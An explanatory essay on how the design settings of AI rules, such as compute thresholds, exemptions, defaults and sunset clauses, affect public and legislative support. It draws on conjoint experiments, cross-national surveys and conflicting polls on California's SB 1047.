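# How the Design Settings of AI Rules Affect Public and Legislative Support

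## The settings of an AI rule and how acceptance is measured

A rule on artificial intelligence (AI) has a purpose and settings, which are features that lawmakers can change while keeping the purpose the same. Examples include the size of the systems the rule covers, the firms it exempts and the date it ends. Two bills with the same purpose can therefore receive quite different levels of support because their settings differ. Researchers can use several methods to find out which settings affect support, but these methods do not all measure the same thing.

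The hypothetical rule in the table is meant to let a government know who is training the largest AI models. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report to an agency every quarter. Small firms are exempt, and the duty ends after five years. The drafters would still have to decide how to treat a developer that disputes that the rule covers it, what late filers must pay, and who may change the threshold. The table fills in these details and lists an alternative to each choice.

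| Setting | In the invented rule | An alternative with the same purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and number | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a sum of money spent on training |
| Exemption | Small firms | No exemption |
| Default | A model above the number falls under the rule unless its developer shows that it should not | A model falls under the rule only once the agency names it |
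| Frequency | Every quarter | Once for each training run |
| Overseer | A government agency | A private auditor |
| Penalty | A fine for each day of delay | Publication of the late filer's name |
| Duration | Five years | No end date |
| Who may change the number | The legislature | The agency |

The number is a coverage threshold, the value above which a rule applies to a person, firm or AI model. A default is the outcome for someone who makes no choice. In the invented rule, a developer that stays silent is covered. Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption, because the classification is automatic but the developer may try to overturn it. The default can also be set either way in rules about individuals, such as people whose writing a developer wants to use as training data. An opt-out rule includes people unless they object, and an opt-in rule includes them only if they agree.

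The five-year limit is a sunset clause, a provision that ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It changes the reversion point, which is the policy that applies if a legislature rejects a proposal. If the legislature rejects the invented rule at the first vote, developers have no duty to report. A failed renewal five years later has the same result. Without the end date, the duty would stay in place unless opponents passed a repeal. An evenly divided legislature could therefore end the rule if it has a sunset clause and keep it if it doesn't.

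### Training compute

The number 10²⁶ is a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers over and over, and every adjustment requires these operations. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

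The number 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros, and legal and technical texts often shorten it to 1e26. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would need roughly 3,200 years to perform that many operations. Ten thousand such chips running together continuously would need about 116 days.

Compute appeals to drafters because a developer can estimate it before training and a regulator can verify it afterwards. It is also expensive, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts as an advantage because a high threshold by itself spares small companies, universities and individual researchers. The invented rule's exemption for small firms may therefore relieve very few developers of any duty. It could still affect support if voters or legislators care about seeing it in the text.

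A rule with a compute threshold also needs to define which computation counts. According to the same article, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates count only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data, whereas the European Union's AI Act also counts later work such as fine-tuning. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ on later improvements. It must file a report if both count, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, but not if only pre-training does.

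The performance a developer can get from a fixed number of operations also rises over time. The article cites estimates that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling the training compute every nine months. Over the five years of the invented rule, that would be six to seven doublings, or a factor of about 100. If the rate held, a developer could by the end use 10²⁴ operations to match the performance that took 10²⁶ at the start, and would have nothing to report. For this reason the article recommends a mechanism for updating the threshold. It also recommends using the threshold as a filter for closer scrutiny, because compute tracks risk only loosely. Who may change the threshold therefore matters more in a rule without an end date than in one that the legislature must reopen after five years.

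### Changes in terms, changes in description

Supporters of a bill can change its terms or how they describe it. The two are easy to confuse, but a useful test is whether any developer's duties would change. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ changes the terms because it brings in models that the rule had left out. Replacing "exempts small firms" with "applies only to larger firms" in a leaflet changes no duties, provided the dividing line between the two sizes stays the same. If support changes anyway, researchers call this a framing effect, which is a change in judgement caused by how someone describes a rule when its terms stay the same.

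Some changes that seem only to describe a rule differently also change what it covers. A drafter might replace a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with what that much computing costs on the day of the vote. Both versions cover the same models that day. But as computing gets cheaper, the fixed sum buys more operations, so the money threshold soon exempts models that the operations threshold would cover.

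To measure how a rule's terms affect support, researchers have to keep the description of those terms consistent. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment on AI rules in seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) gave all the features neutral labels of comparable length and opened each block of questions with a short text on both the benefits and the risks of AI. These precautions reduce the influence of wording but don't fully remove it, because respondents always see a term in some particular wording.

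A default can affect both what people do once a rule is in force and whether they accept the rule in the first place. To study behaviour, a researcher would assign different defaults to developers and count how many file reports. To study acceptance, the researcher would describe different defaults to voters or legislators and count how many favour each version. Suppose automatic coverage brought in 90 developers out of 100 and coverage by application only 40. Those figures would be useful evidence of how well the rule works, but not of how popular it is. The default that brings in the most developers could even reduce support for the rule if voters find it heavy-handed.

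### What each kind of evidence can show

Acceptance can mean public support, which is the share of survey respondents who say they favour a rule, or legislative acceptance, which is whether lawmakers and executives sponsor, amend, pass, sign, veto or strike it. High public support does not guarantee passage, and officials can disagree among themselves. For example, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which used a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

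The simplest measure of public support is a single poll question. Lundgren and Tallberg included one, asking how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation". Researchers can use such a question to measure overall support and, by repeating it, track changes over time, but they can't learn which regulation people have in mind. It is also easy to agree when the question mentions no drawbacks. Nettle, Chrisp and colleagues, in *What do British people want from a welfare system?*, point out that researchers find support for both higher public spending and lower taxes in the same populations when they ask about each separately. They conclude that every policy is a bundle of attractive and unattractive features, and that researchers should measure how much each feature adds to or takes away from support.

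A split-sample experiment partly solves this problem. The researcher randomly shows half the respondents the invented rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ and the other half the same rule with 10²⁵, then compares support. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the number. Small differences are hard to detect, however, because with 1,000 people in each half and support near 60 per cent, sampling error alone can shift the gap by about four points either way. And if the two versions differ in both the number and the exemption, the experiment measures only the combined effect. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto set out to fix this weakness in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, the article that brought the conjoint method into political science.

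In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate the effect of each feature separately. Nettle and colleagues gave 800 British adults 15 choices each between two welfare schemes. Each scheme had ten randomly varied features, including the size of the payment, the income tax rates and the effect on poverty. From the resulting 12,000 choices, the researchers could estimate how a higher tax rate changed a scheme's chance of being chosen, averaged over the other features. The method suits AI rules because they also combine several features. But the task is artificial, since respondents judge tables of short phrases without hearing campaign arguments and usually cannot reject both proposals.

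A public consultation collects views from people who chose to write in. Officials can learn which objections exist, what firms expect compliance to cost and where a definition fails. The count of letters for and against is a poor guide to public opinion, because people with the most at stake write the most and organised groups can send many letters. If 900 of 1,000 submissions oppose the invented rule, the agency has learned that the rule's opponents are motivated, but not what share of the public opposes it.

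The evidence on legislative acceptance consists of votes and bill texts. A roll-call vote shows who preferred the final text, with all its settings, to what would apply if the bill failed. It doesn't show which setting won a given member over, and members also vote with their party or in exchange for support elsewhere. Bills that leaders expect to lose may never reach the floor, so the recorded votes cover a selected group of bills. An amendment history is more informative about settings. If a sponsor raises a threshold in committee and two opponents then change sides, the new threshold may be the reason. But committees tend to change several settings at once, lobbying and news coverage change over the same period, and nobody can observe how the members would have voted under the old threshold. Most evidence about actual AI bills is of this kind, and it supports claims about what happened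 to one bill better than claims about a setting's general effect.

### The marginal mean

Researchers often summarise a conjoint experiment with the marginal mean, the average rate at which people choose proposals with a given feature, across all combinations of the other features. Lundgren and Tallberg write it as

$$\mathrm{MM}_l = E[\,Y_i \mid X_k = l\,]$$

Here *X<sub>k</sub>* is a setting, *l* is one of its possible values, and *Y<sub>i</sub>* equals 1 if the respondent picked the proposal and 0 if not. In a simple sample, the formula equals the number of times people picked a proposal where *X<sub>k</sub>* is *l*, divided by the number of times they saw one.

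Suppose the invented rule varies in two settings only. Small firms are exempt or they are not, and the duty lasts five years or has no end date. That gives four possible proposals and six possible pairs. Respondents meet each pair once, with these results:

| Pair | Proposal A | Proposal B | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exemption, five years | Exemption, no end date | A |
| 2 | Exemption, five years | No exemption, five years | A |
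| 3 | No exemption, no end date | Exemption, five years | B |
| 4 | Exemption, no end date | No exemption, five years | A |
| 5 | No exemption, no end date | Exemption, no end date | B |
| 6 | No exemption, five years | No exemption, no end date | B |

Proposals with the exemption appear six times, twice in pair 1 and once each in pairs 2 to 5. Respondents picked five of them, so the marginal mean is 5/6, or 0.83. They picked one of the six proposals without the exemption, which gives 1/6, or 0.17. They picked three of the six proposals with a five-year limit and three of the six with no end date, so both marginal means are 0.50. In this tiny sample, the exemption largely determined which proposals respondents picked, and the duration made no difference on average.

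Both proposals in pair 1 contain the exemption, so one had to win and the other had to lose, whatever people thought of exemptions. Such pairs pull a marginal mean towards 0.50. This is why the marginal mean is 0.83 rather than 1, even though the proposal with the exemption won in all four pairs where only one proposal had it.

Many studies report a related quantity, the average marginal component effect, which is the change in a proposal's chance of winning when one feature moves from a baseline value to another. For the exemption, it is 0.83 minus 0.17, or 67 points when calculated from the unrounded figures. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, showed that this quantity can mislead when researchers compare groups, because it depends on the baseline. Suppose older respondents pick yearly, quarterly and monthly reporting at rates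 of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, while younger respondents pick all three at 0.50. With yearly reporting as the baseline, the effect of quarterly reporting is ten points among older respondents and zero among younger ones, although both groups pick it equally often. Leeper and colleagues recommend marginal means for such comparisons.

Marginal means also depend on which other features the researchers included and how often each appeared, because they average over those features. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai stress this point for the component effect. If half the proposals carried a ruinous fine, an exemption for small firms would probably look more valuable than it would if the fines were mild.

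### Why a five-point preference is not five per cent more support

Suppose a large experiment finds marginal means of 0.525 with the exemption and 0.475 without it. Participants said which of two proposals they preferred, but not whether they wanted either one, so the result does not show that the exemption raises support for the rule by five per cent, or by five points.

A country where everybody favours the invented rule in any form and one where everybody opposes it in any form can both produce exactly these marginal means, because respondents in either country can still lean slightly towards the exemption when they have to choose. The exemption would not change the level of support in either country. To avoid marginal means being misread as levels of support, Lundgren and Tallberg also had respondents rate each proposal from 1 to 7, and found that even the less preferred options averaged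 above the midpoint. Ratings are imperfect too. Chinese respondents rated all proposals higher than respondents elsewhere did, which the two researchers attributed to habits of answering.

The gap in support could also be far larger than five points. If half of all pairs share the feature, marginal means of 0.525 and 0.475 imply that the exemption won 55 per cent of the pairs in which only one proposal had it. If 55 per cent of respondents prefer a rule with the exemption to an otherwise identical rule without it, the choice data fit two opposite cases equally well. If the 55 per cent would reject the rule without an exemption and the other 45 per cent would accept it either way, adding the exemption raises support by 55 points. If instead the 45 per cent would accept the rule only without an exemption, and the 55 per cent have a mild preference that never changes their verdict, adding it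 lowers support by 45 points.

A feature can have a positive average effect even if most people prefer the rule without it. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that this can happen because the average effect combines how many people hold a preference with how much weight they give it. *Conjoint Controversy* (Imai, 2020) goes through that paper's example of five voters choosing among candidates who differ in sex and party. Three voters prefer men but care more about party; two prefer women and care more about sex than party. The average effect of being male is −1/15, although a majority prefers a man to a woman of the same party. For an AI rule, a minority of voters with strong feelings about the exemption could likewise outweigh a majority with weak ones.

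Imai also restates the original interpretation of the average effect as a difference in expected vote share. That interpretation fits an election between two candidates, which resembles the choice between two proposals in a conjoint task. But a legislature usually chooses between one bill and the reversion point, so a member who prefers the version with the exemption may still vote against it.

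## Which features of an AI rule the public weighs most

When people in seven countries chose between AI rules, they cared far more about what a rule was for than about who would write it or whether it would be national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals and chose between the two in each pair. Three pairs were about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare.

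The proposals varied in whether they would strengthen people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents picked safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They picked proposals developed by government authorities about three points more often than those developed by technology firms, and favored international rules over national ones by about the same margin.

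A three-point difference is small. Respondents picked whichever proposal came first in the pair 56 per cent of the time, so position on the screen alone produced a gap of nearly 12 points. Random assignment keeps this habit from biasing the other estimates, but the habit suggests that people held some of their preferences lightly.

The ratings show the same pattern. The least popular combination was an innovation rule that firms develop at the national level. Adding up the estimated effects gives it an average rating of about 4.5 on the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. The most popular combination, a safety rule that governments develop internationally, comes to about 4.8. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that the current American approach, which emphasizes innovation and self-regulation, is out of line with what citizens want. They are right about which options people prefer, but on average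 people still mildly supported the least popular combination.

The rule's purpose, which is not a design setting, has the largest effect. The experiment did not vary thresholds, defaults or opt-outs, and it did not include costs, penalties or expiry dates. Voters might treat some settings as signs of purpose, for example by reading a lower threshold as a commitment to safety. Those settings could then have effects larger than three points, but these data can't show whether they do.

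The second feature also differs slightly from the choice of an overseer, because the proposals named who would develop the rule but not who would enforce it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) comes closer to the question of enforcement, with a survey of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. In that survey, 78 per cent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at six or more out of ten. But when asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Multinational partnerships and public-private partnerships came next, ahead of private firms and the US government. Many Americans therefore seem to want oversight without having settled on who should provide it, which leaves drafters some room in choosing an overseer.

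### Differences between countries and uses of AI

The pooled results average across countries where respondents' preferences differ. The table shows Lundgren and Tallberg's gaps in percentage points, with a minus sign where respondents preferred the opposite. An asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
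|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |

Respondents in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States gave safety the most weight. In China, the strongest preference was for government over firms, and respondents also preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth through technology, and that the publics of the two leading AI powers are less willing to share authority over AI. These explanations are plausible but hard to test with seven countries that differ in many ways. Legislators would learn more from the row for their own country than from the pooled figure.

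The area in which AI is used made less difference. People favored safety by 12 to 14 points in all three areas. Their preference for government over firms disappeared in the workplace, and their preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at five points compared with about two in the other areas. All three areas concern how people use AI. The public may have weaker views on rules about how developers build it, such as a requirement to report large training runs.

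Respondents who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favored safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made little difference to any of the three preferences. Support for safety rules could therefore shift with news about AI, even if party loyalties don't change.

### Respondents with high education and income

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 respondents who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. The groups did not differ clearly on national versus international rules.

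The two researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the mix of countries may explain part of the result. Respondents with high incomes made up 35 per cent of the sample in China and 48 per cent in India, compared with about 13 per cent in each of Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Safety also counted least in China and India, and government counted most in China. A pooled elite group with many Chinese and Indian members would therefore show some of the same pattern even if rich and poor agreed within every country.

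Knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the weaker safety preference. Respondents who answered three factual questions about AI correctly leaned more towards government than others did, but gave safety about the same weight.

Income also affects whether people name an overseer at all. In the survey by Sargent and colleagues, the odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none of the above" were nearly three times as high for people with household incomes of $100,000 or more as for those below $25,000, holding other characteristics constant. The odds of choosing a multinational partnership were a little over twice as high, while the odds of choosing the US government did not clearly differ.

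Neither study sampled legislators. Most legislators probably resemble the elite group in education and income, but they also answer to parties, donors and lobbyists, so these gaps are weak evidence about how they would vote.

### Which AI systems people would prohibit

A rule's scope depends partly on which systems people find objectionable. In a 2019 survey for *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, Ehret (2022) showed 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China pairs of algorithms and asked which of the two the authorities should prohibit. The algorithms differed in seven features: the risk of unemployment for people like the respondent, the creation of new jobs, privacy, discrimination, how easily people could understand the algorithm, whether it made choices between humans and things, and where it would operate.

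A high risk of unemployment made Germans 15 points more likely to prohibit an algorithm, and Britons and Chileans 11 points more likely. The effect was about seven points in China, and a somewhat high risk had the same effect in India. New jobs lowered the chance of prohibition by 7 to 14 points, depending on the country.

The countries differed more on ethical features. Collecting data without consent raised the chance of prohibition by 22 points in Germany and 14 in the United Kingdom, but had no detectable effect in Chile. Discrimination raised it by 17 points in Germany and had no clear effect in China or India.

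Ehret then used the estimates to predict choices about extreme cases. One was an algorithm that discriminates, shares data without consent and is impossible to understand, but creates jobs and puts nobody out of work. Despite its economic benefits, Germans were more likely than average to prohibit it, and respondents in the other four countries were no less likely than average to do so. Another was an ethically sound algorithm that destroys jobs and creates none. Germans were less likely than average to prohibit it, and the predictions for the other four countries were close to the average.

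The samples were small, averaging fewer than 200 people per country, and came from opt-in online panels. The Indian sample was mostly urban, educated and male. Because respondents were forced to choose, the results cannot show how many people want any prohibition at all. The features described AI systems, so the results reveal more about what people want a rule to cover than about how they want it to work.

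### Single provisions of a California bill

The evidence closest to an actual bill is the August 2024 *Poll* by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which asked 1,000 California voters about separate provisions of Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of advanced AI to test for safety and made them liable for catastrophic harm. Anthropic, an AI developer, had proposed amendments, and AIPI asked voters whether they preferred the existing provisions or weaker ones.

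| Provision | Preferred the stricter version | Preferred the weaker version | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce safety standards before harm occurs, or hold firms liable only afterwards | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Protect whistleblowers broadly, including contractors, or only direct employees reporting certain violations | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Keep the Frontier Model Division, a new state agency, or remove it | 56% | 16% | 28% |
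| Forbid companies to redact their public safety protocols, or allow it | 51% | 25% | 24% |

Voters preferred the stricter version of every provision, by margins of 26 to 52 points. They favored enforcement before harm more strongly than a new state agency, and more of them accepted redactions than any other change. The margin of error was 4.9 points, so the five-point difference between the agency and the redactions could be chance, but the difference between those two provisions and the others is too large to be.

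AIPI campaigns for regulation. Its stated mission includes using public opinion to "pressure lawmakers to take action", and it published the results to oppose the amendments. The figures may still be accurate, but the institute chose the questions and the arguments that voters heard, though these did include the claim that the bill would harm innovation. Voters could support every strict provision without giving anything up or weighing any cost to themselves, such as higher prices or taxes.

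The same poll suggests that support for a bill's parts can be a misleading guide to support for the whole bill. More than 80 per cent of voters supported each of four elements of the bill: safety measures, cybersecurity protections, an emergency shutdown and liability for catastrophic harm. However, 65 per cent supported the bill itself, and other polls with different wording produced different totals.

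Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 3,610 registered American voters in February 2024 for the Program for Public Consultation. They used a more careful procedure, in which respondents read a briefing and judged arguments for and against the proposals. Experts on both sides of the debate had reviewed the text. Afterwards, 81 per cent favoured requiring AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a test before use, 77 per cent favoured government audits, and 72 per cent favoured making companies tell the government, on request, how they had trained a program. Over 70 per cent supported a new federal agency.

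Majorities in both parties found every argument for and against training disclosure convincing. They still supported disclosure, though less than they supported testing. The two polls asked about different programs and duties, but in both, preventing harm drew more support than disclosure. This suggests that a solid majority would initially support a reporting rule, with some sympathy for the objections.

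### Cost and strictness in climate agreements

Researchers know much more about how cost affects support for climate policy than about how it affects support for AI rules. *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013) reports a conjoint experiment on international agreements to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The experiment surveyed 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in summer 2012, and each respondent chose between four pairs of agreements.

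The agreements varied in six features. One was the average household cost, which ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) and which respondents saw as a monthly sum. The others were how countries would share the costs, how many would take part, how much of the world's emissions those countries produced, who would monitor them, and what sanction a country would face for missing its target.

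Cost had the largest effect. In the working-paper version, *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012), raising the cost from 0.5 to 1 per cent of GDP made people ten percentage points less likely to choose an agreement. For an American household, this was an increase from about $53 to $107 a month. Further increases lowered support at roughly the same rate. In Germany, each additional €10 a month lowered support by 1.9 points. In a later study described by ECONtribute, a German economics research cluster, support in Germany fell by seven points when the monthly cost rose from €39 to €77 and carbon prices abroad stayed low. That is a similar drop of about 1.8 points for each €10.

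Other features could make up for part of the cost. Support was nine points higher for agreements with 80 participating countries than for those with 20, and 15 points higher for those with 160. People also preferred monitoring by an independent commission to self-monitoring by national governments. According to *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan, 2013), changes in design were enough to turn majority rejection into majority acceptance in three of the four countries. In the United States, they raised support from 29 to 47 per cent.

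Respondents preferred a low sanction to none, though this was clear only in France and Germany, but a medium sanction lowered support by two points and a high one by five. Bechtel and Scheve expressed the sanctions as sums per household, equal to 5, 15 and 20 per cent of the monthly cost at 2 per cent of GDP, or about $11, $32 and $43 a month for Americans. Respondents may have disliked high sanctions because their own households would pay them, rather than because they thought the sanctions too harsh.

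The effects were similar in all four countries, perhaps because all four are rich democracies. National views on AI differ widely, but the three of these countries that Lundgren and Tallberg studied all put safety well ahead of innovation.

### When firms pay

The direct effect of price on support for climate agreements probably does not carry over to compute-reporting rules for AI. A household that supports a climate agreement agrees to a monthly bill. Under a compute-reporting rule, a few developers pay, and users would hardly notice even if the developers passed on the full cost. If compliance cost a developer $1 million a year and it had ten million paying users, each would pay ten cents more a year. Bechtel and Scheve estimated that Americans' support for climate agreements falls by 1.7 points for every $10 a month in household costs. At that rate, the loss of support from an extra ten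 cents a year would be far too small for any survey to detect.

The dislike of heavy sanctions may not carry over to AI rules either. A fine on a developer costs the respondent nothing, and 80 per cent of the California voters in AIPI's poll wanted liability for catastrophic harm. People may favour stricter AI rules than they would if they had to pay for them, which is a reason to be wary of high approval figures for strict provisions.

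Arguments about cost can still reduce support. In the conference paper *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulation and the alternatives to government action. They surveyed people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and August 2024. In most policy areas, mentioning the costs of regulation lowered support more than any other argument. Opponents of a reporting rule can say that it will slow innovation or drive companies abroad without showing that it would raise anyone's bills, and voters may believe them whatever filing a report actually costs.

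Some people also have a personal stake in what firms pay. Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve (2017), in *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods*, argue that the cost of cutting emissions in people's own industry helps explain whether they support climate policy. Employees of AI developers might react to AI rules the same way. They are too few to shift a national poll, but they could matter in a state or district where the industry is concentrated.

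The effect of participation is more likely to apply to AI rules, because it seems to depend on whether people think an agreement is effective and fair. Bechtel and Scheve had respondents play a game in which they could give away part of a gift card. Those who gave more when their partner gave more were almost twice as sensitive to the number of countries in an agreement. Voters with the same sense of reciprocity might accept stricter AI rules at home if rival countries adopted them too. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans were indifferent to international AI rules, but this does not refute the possibility, because they told respondents only that a rule would be international, not whether it would bind China.

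## How wording and the alternatives on offer change support for the same rule

Three polls of Californians in August and September 2024 had conflicting results on Senate Bill 1047. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled Californians on the bill and its separate provisions on 4 and 5 August, and found 65 per cent for the bill and 25 per cent against. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported a poll of 1,005 likely voters from 9 to 12 August for the California Chamber of Commerce, a business association. In that poll, 28 per cent supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it. AIPI then agreed the wording of a new poll with Dean Ball, a George Mason University researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. In that poll, held in mid-September, 62 per cent of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters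 Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

The two August polls differ by 37 points in support. With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points. It is also unlikely that a third of the electorate turned against the bill within a week and supported it again a month later.

### What respondents read

The Chamber's respondents and those in the joint poll by AIPI and Ball read very different accounts of the bill.

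| Part of the question | Chamber of Commerce poll | Joint poll |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-in | AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs | None |
| Who must comply | "Small startup companies" | Developers of large AI models |
| What they must do | Carry out "orders from state bureaucrats" | Adopt safety protocols, undergo audits and certify compliance |
| Enforcement | Fines of possibly tens of millions of dollars | Civil actions by the attorney general |
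| Argument against | Companies would leave and take jobs with them | Power would concentrate in the AI industry, and open-source AI would suffer |
| Argument for | None | AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons |

The phrase about startups was misleading. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, or that a developer had altered at a cost of more than $10 million. Few small startups could spend that much. The line about bureaucrats was also slanted, because developers would have written the details of their own safety protocols. A spokeswoman for the Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language on financial penalties. The bill did contain penalties, but the Chamber's respondents read only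 about those and not about the harm the bill was meant to prevent.

AIPI's own wording made the bill easy to like. In its next survey, later in August, AIPI described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions", a standard few people object to. The survey found 70 per cent support.

### Why no single phrase explains the gap

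Too many other things differed between the polls to attribute the gap to the mention of startups. The Chamber's respondents had just read about investment and jobs, and they saw an argument for only one side. They could also answer "neutral", which 26 per cent did. The pollsters drew separate samples, and by September legislators had amended the bill, partly to meet Anthropic's objections.

Counting only respondents who took a side gives a rough check on the effect of the neutral option. Among them, support was 38 per cent in the Chamber's poll, 72 per cent in AIPI's August poll and 71 per cent in the joint poll. The August polls still differ by 34 points, so the neutral option explains little of the gap unless the neutral respondents leaned heavily towards the bill. Only a split-sample experiment that changed a single phrase could separate the effects of mentioning startups, mentioning bureaucrats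 and omitting an argument in favour.

Like AIPI, the Chamber had an interest in the result. It publicised its figures just before the final floor votes, at first without the full results. Support also varied across polls from the bill's supporters, from 59 per cent in an AIPI survey in July to 77 per cent in a May poll for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill. The joint poll deserves more trust than either August poll because Ball had good reason to object to wording that favoured the bill. Its result was close to AIPI's, which suggests that a majority of Californians supported the bill when they heard both sides.

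That majority was not firm. The joint poll then asked the same people which side they agreed with more. After further arguments, 54 per cent sided with supporters and 28 per cent with opponents. When the pollsters also named prominent people and groups on each side, the figures were 48 and 33 per cent. In that last question, critics claimed, among other things, that the bill could hurt startups and smaller companies, but supporters still led by 15 points. The claim therefore did not turn respondents against the bill when they also read a reply, although agreeing with a side is not quite the same as supporting a bill.

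Naming the bill's supporters and critics seems to have affected Democrats most. In the opening question, 68 per cent of Democrats supported the bill, but only 50 per cent sided with its supporters after learning who they were. The Republican figures were 53 and 47 per cent. The listed critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic House Speaker, and the listed supporters included Elon Musk. Party loyalty is a plausible explanation, though the arguments in the question changed along with the names.

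The quality of the opposing argument may also affect support, and a sponsor who writes both sides of a question can weaken the other side's case without leaving it out. In AIPI's early August poll, opponents claimed that the bill would harm innovation and that its supporters were fear-mongering, and only 16 per cent of voters agreed with them. In the joint poll, opponents argued that the bill could concentrate power, that AI laws should address current harms and that the federal government should deal with long-term risks, and 28 per cent agreed.

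### What the rule competes with

Pollsters can also change the result by changing the alternative, even when the description of the rule stays the same. The Chamber asked whether the federal or the state level was the better place for policies on safe AI, and respondents chose the federal level by 51 to 25 per cent. The joint poll asked whether California should take the lead if Congress did not act or leave AI regulation to the federal government alone, and respondents preferred California taking the lead by 47 to 34 per cent. A federal law looks like a better alternative to a state law if people can assume that Congress will pass one.

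The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) tested this more systematically in June 2026 with 1,007 likely voters across the United States, and its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full questions. Voters chose between pairs of policies for AI and pairs of policies for local data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI. The AI options were a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe, "guardrails" in the form of mandatory safety and security measures, and no regulation, with users alone responsible for illegal activity.

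| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban on more powerful AI, or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Guardrails, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban on new local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Ban on new local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |
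| Data centres with AI guardrails, or data centres with no AI rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |

Support for the data-centre ban fell by 19 points when guardrails became the alternative, even though the ban was worded identically in both pairings. Support for the AI ban, whose wording changed by only a few words, fell by 42 points.

This can happen without anyone changing their mind. A voter who ranks guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation last will pick the ban over no regulation, but guardrails over the ban. AIPI listed no smaller sample for these questions, so the same people probably answered them all. If so, at least 42 per cent of voters picked the AI ban over no regulation but did not pick it over guardrails, which means the ban was not their clear first choice.

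When a poll asks only whether people support or oppose a rule, respondents have to assume what would happen without it. They may support a ban if they expect no rules otherwise, but oppose it if they expect a milder law. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of 1,320 American adults opposed local data centres in June and July 2026, much closer to the 57 per cent in AIPI's poll than to the 38 per cent. Perhaps most people imagine a data centre without special AI rules unless someone mentions them, but the two organisations also sampled different groups.

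The order of the options is unlikely to explain the fall. AIPI listed each ban second when the alternative was no regulation and first when it was guardrails. If respondents saw the options in that order and tended to pick the first, as respondents did in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the order would have raised support for the bans when the alternative was guardrails. A greater weakness is that AIPI made the guardrails very attractive. In the data-centre questions, the guardrails could include worker retraining as well as safety requirements, and AIPI told respondents nothing about what any of this would cost.

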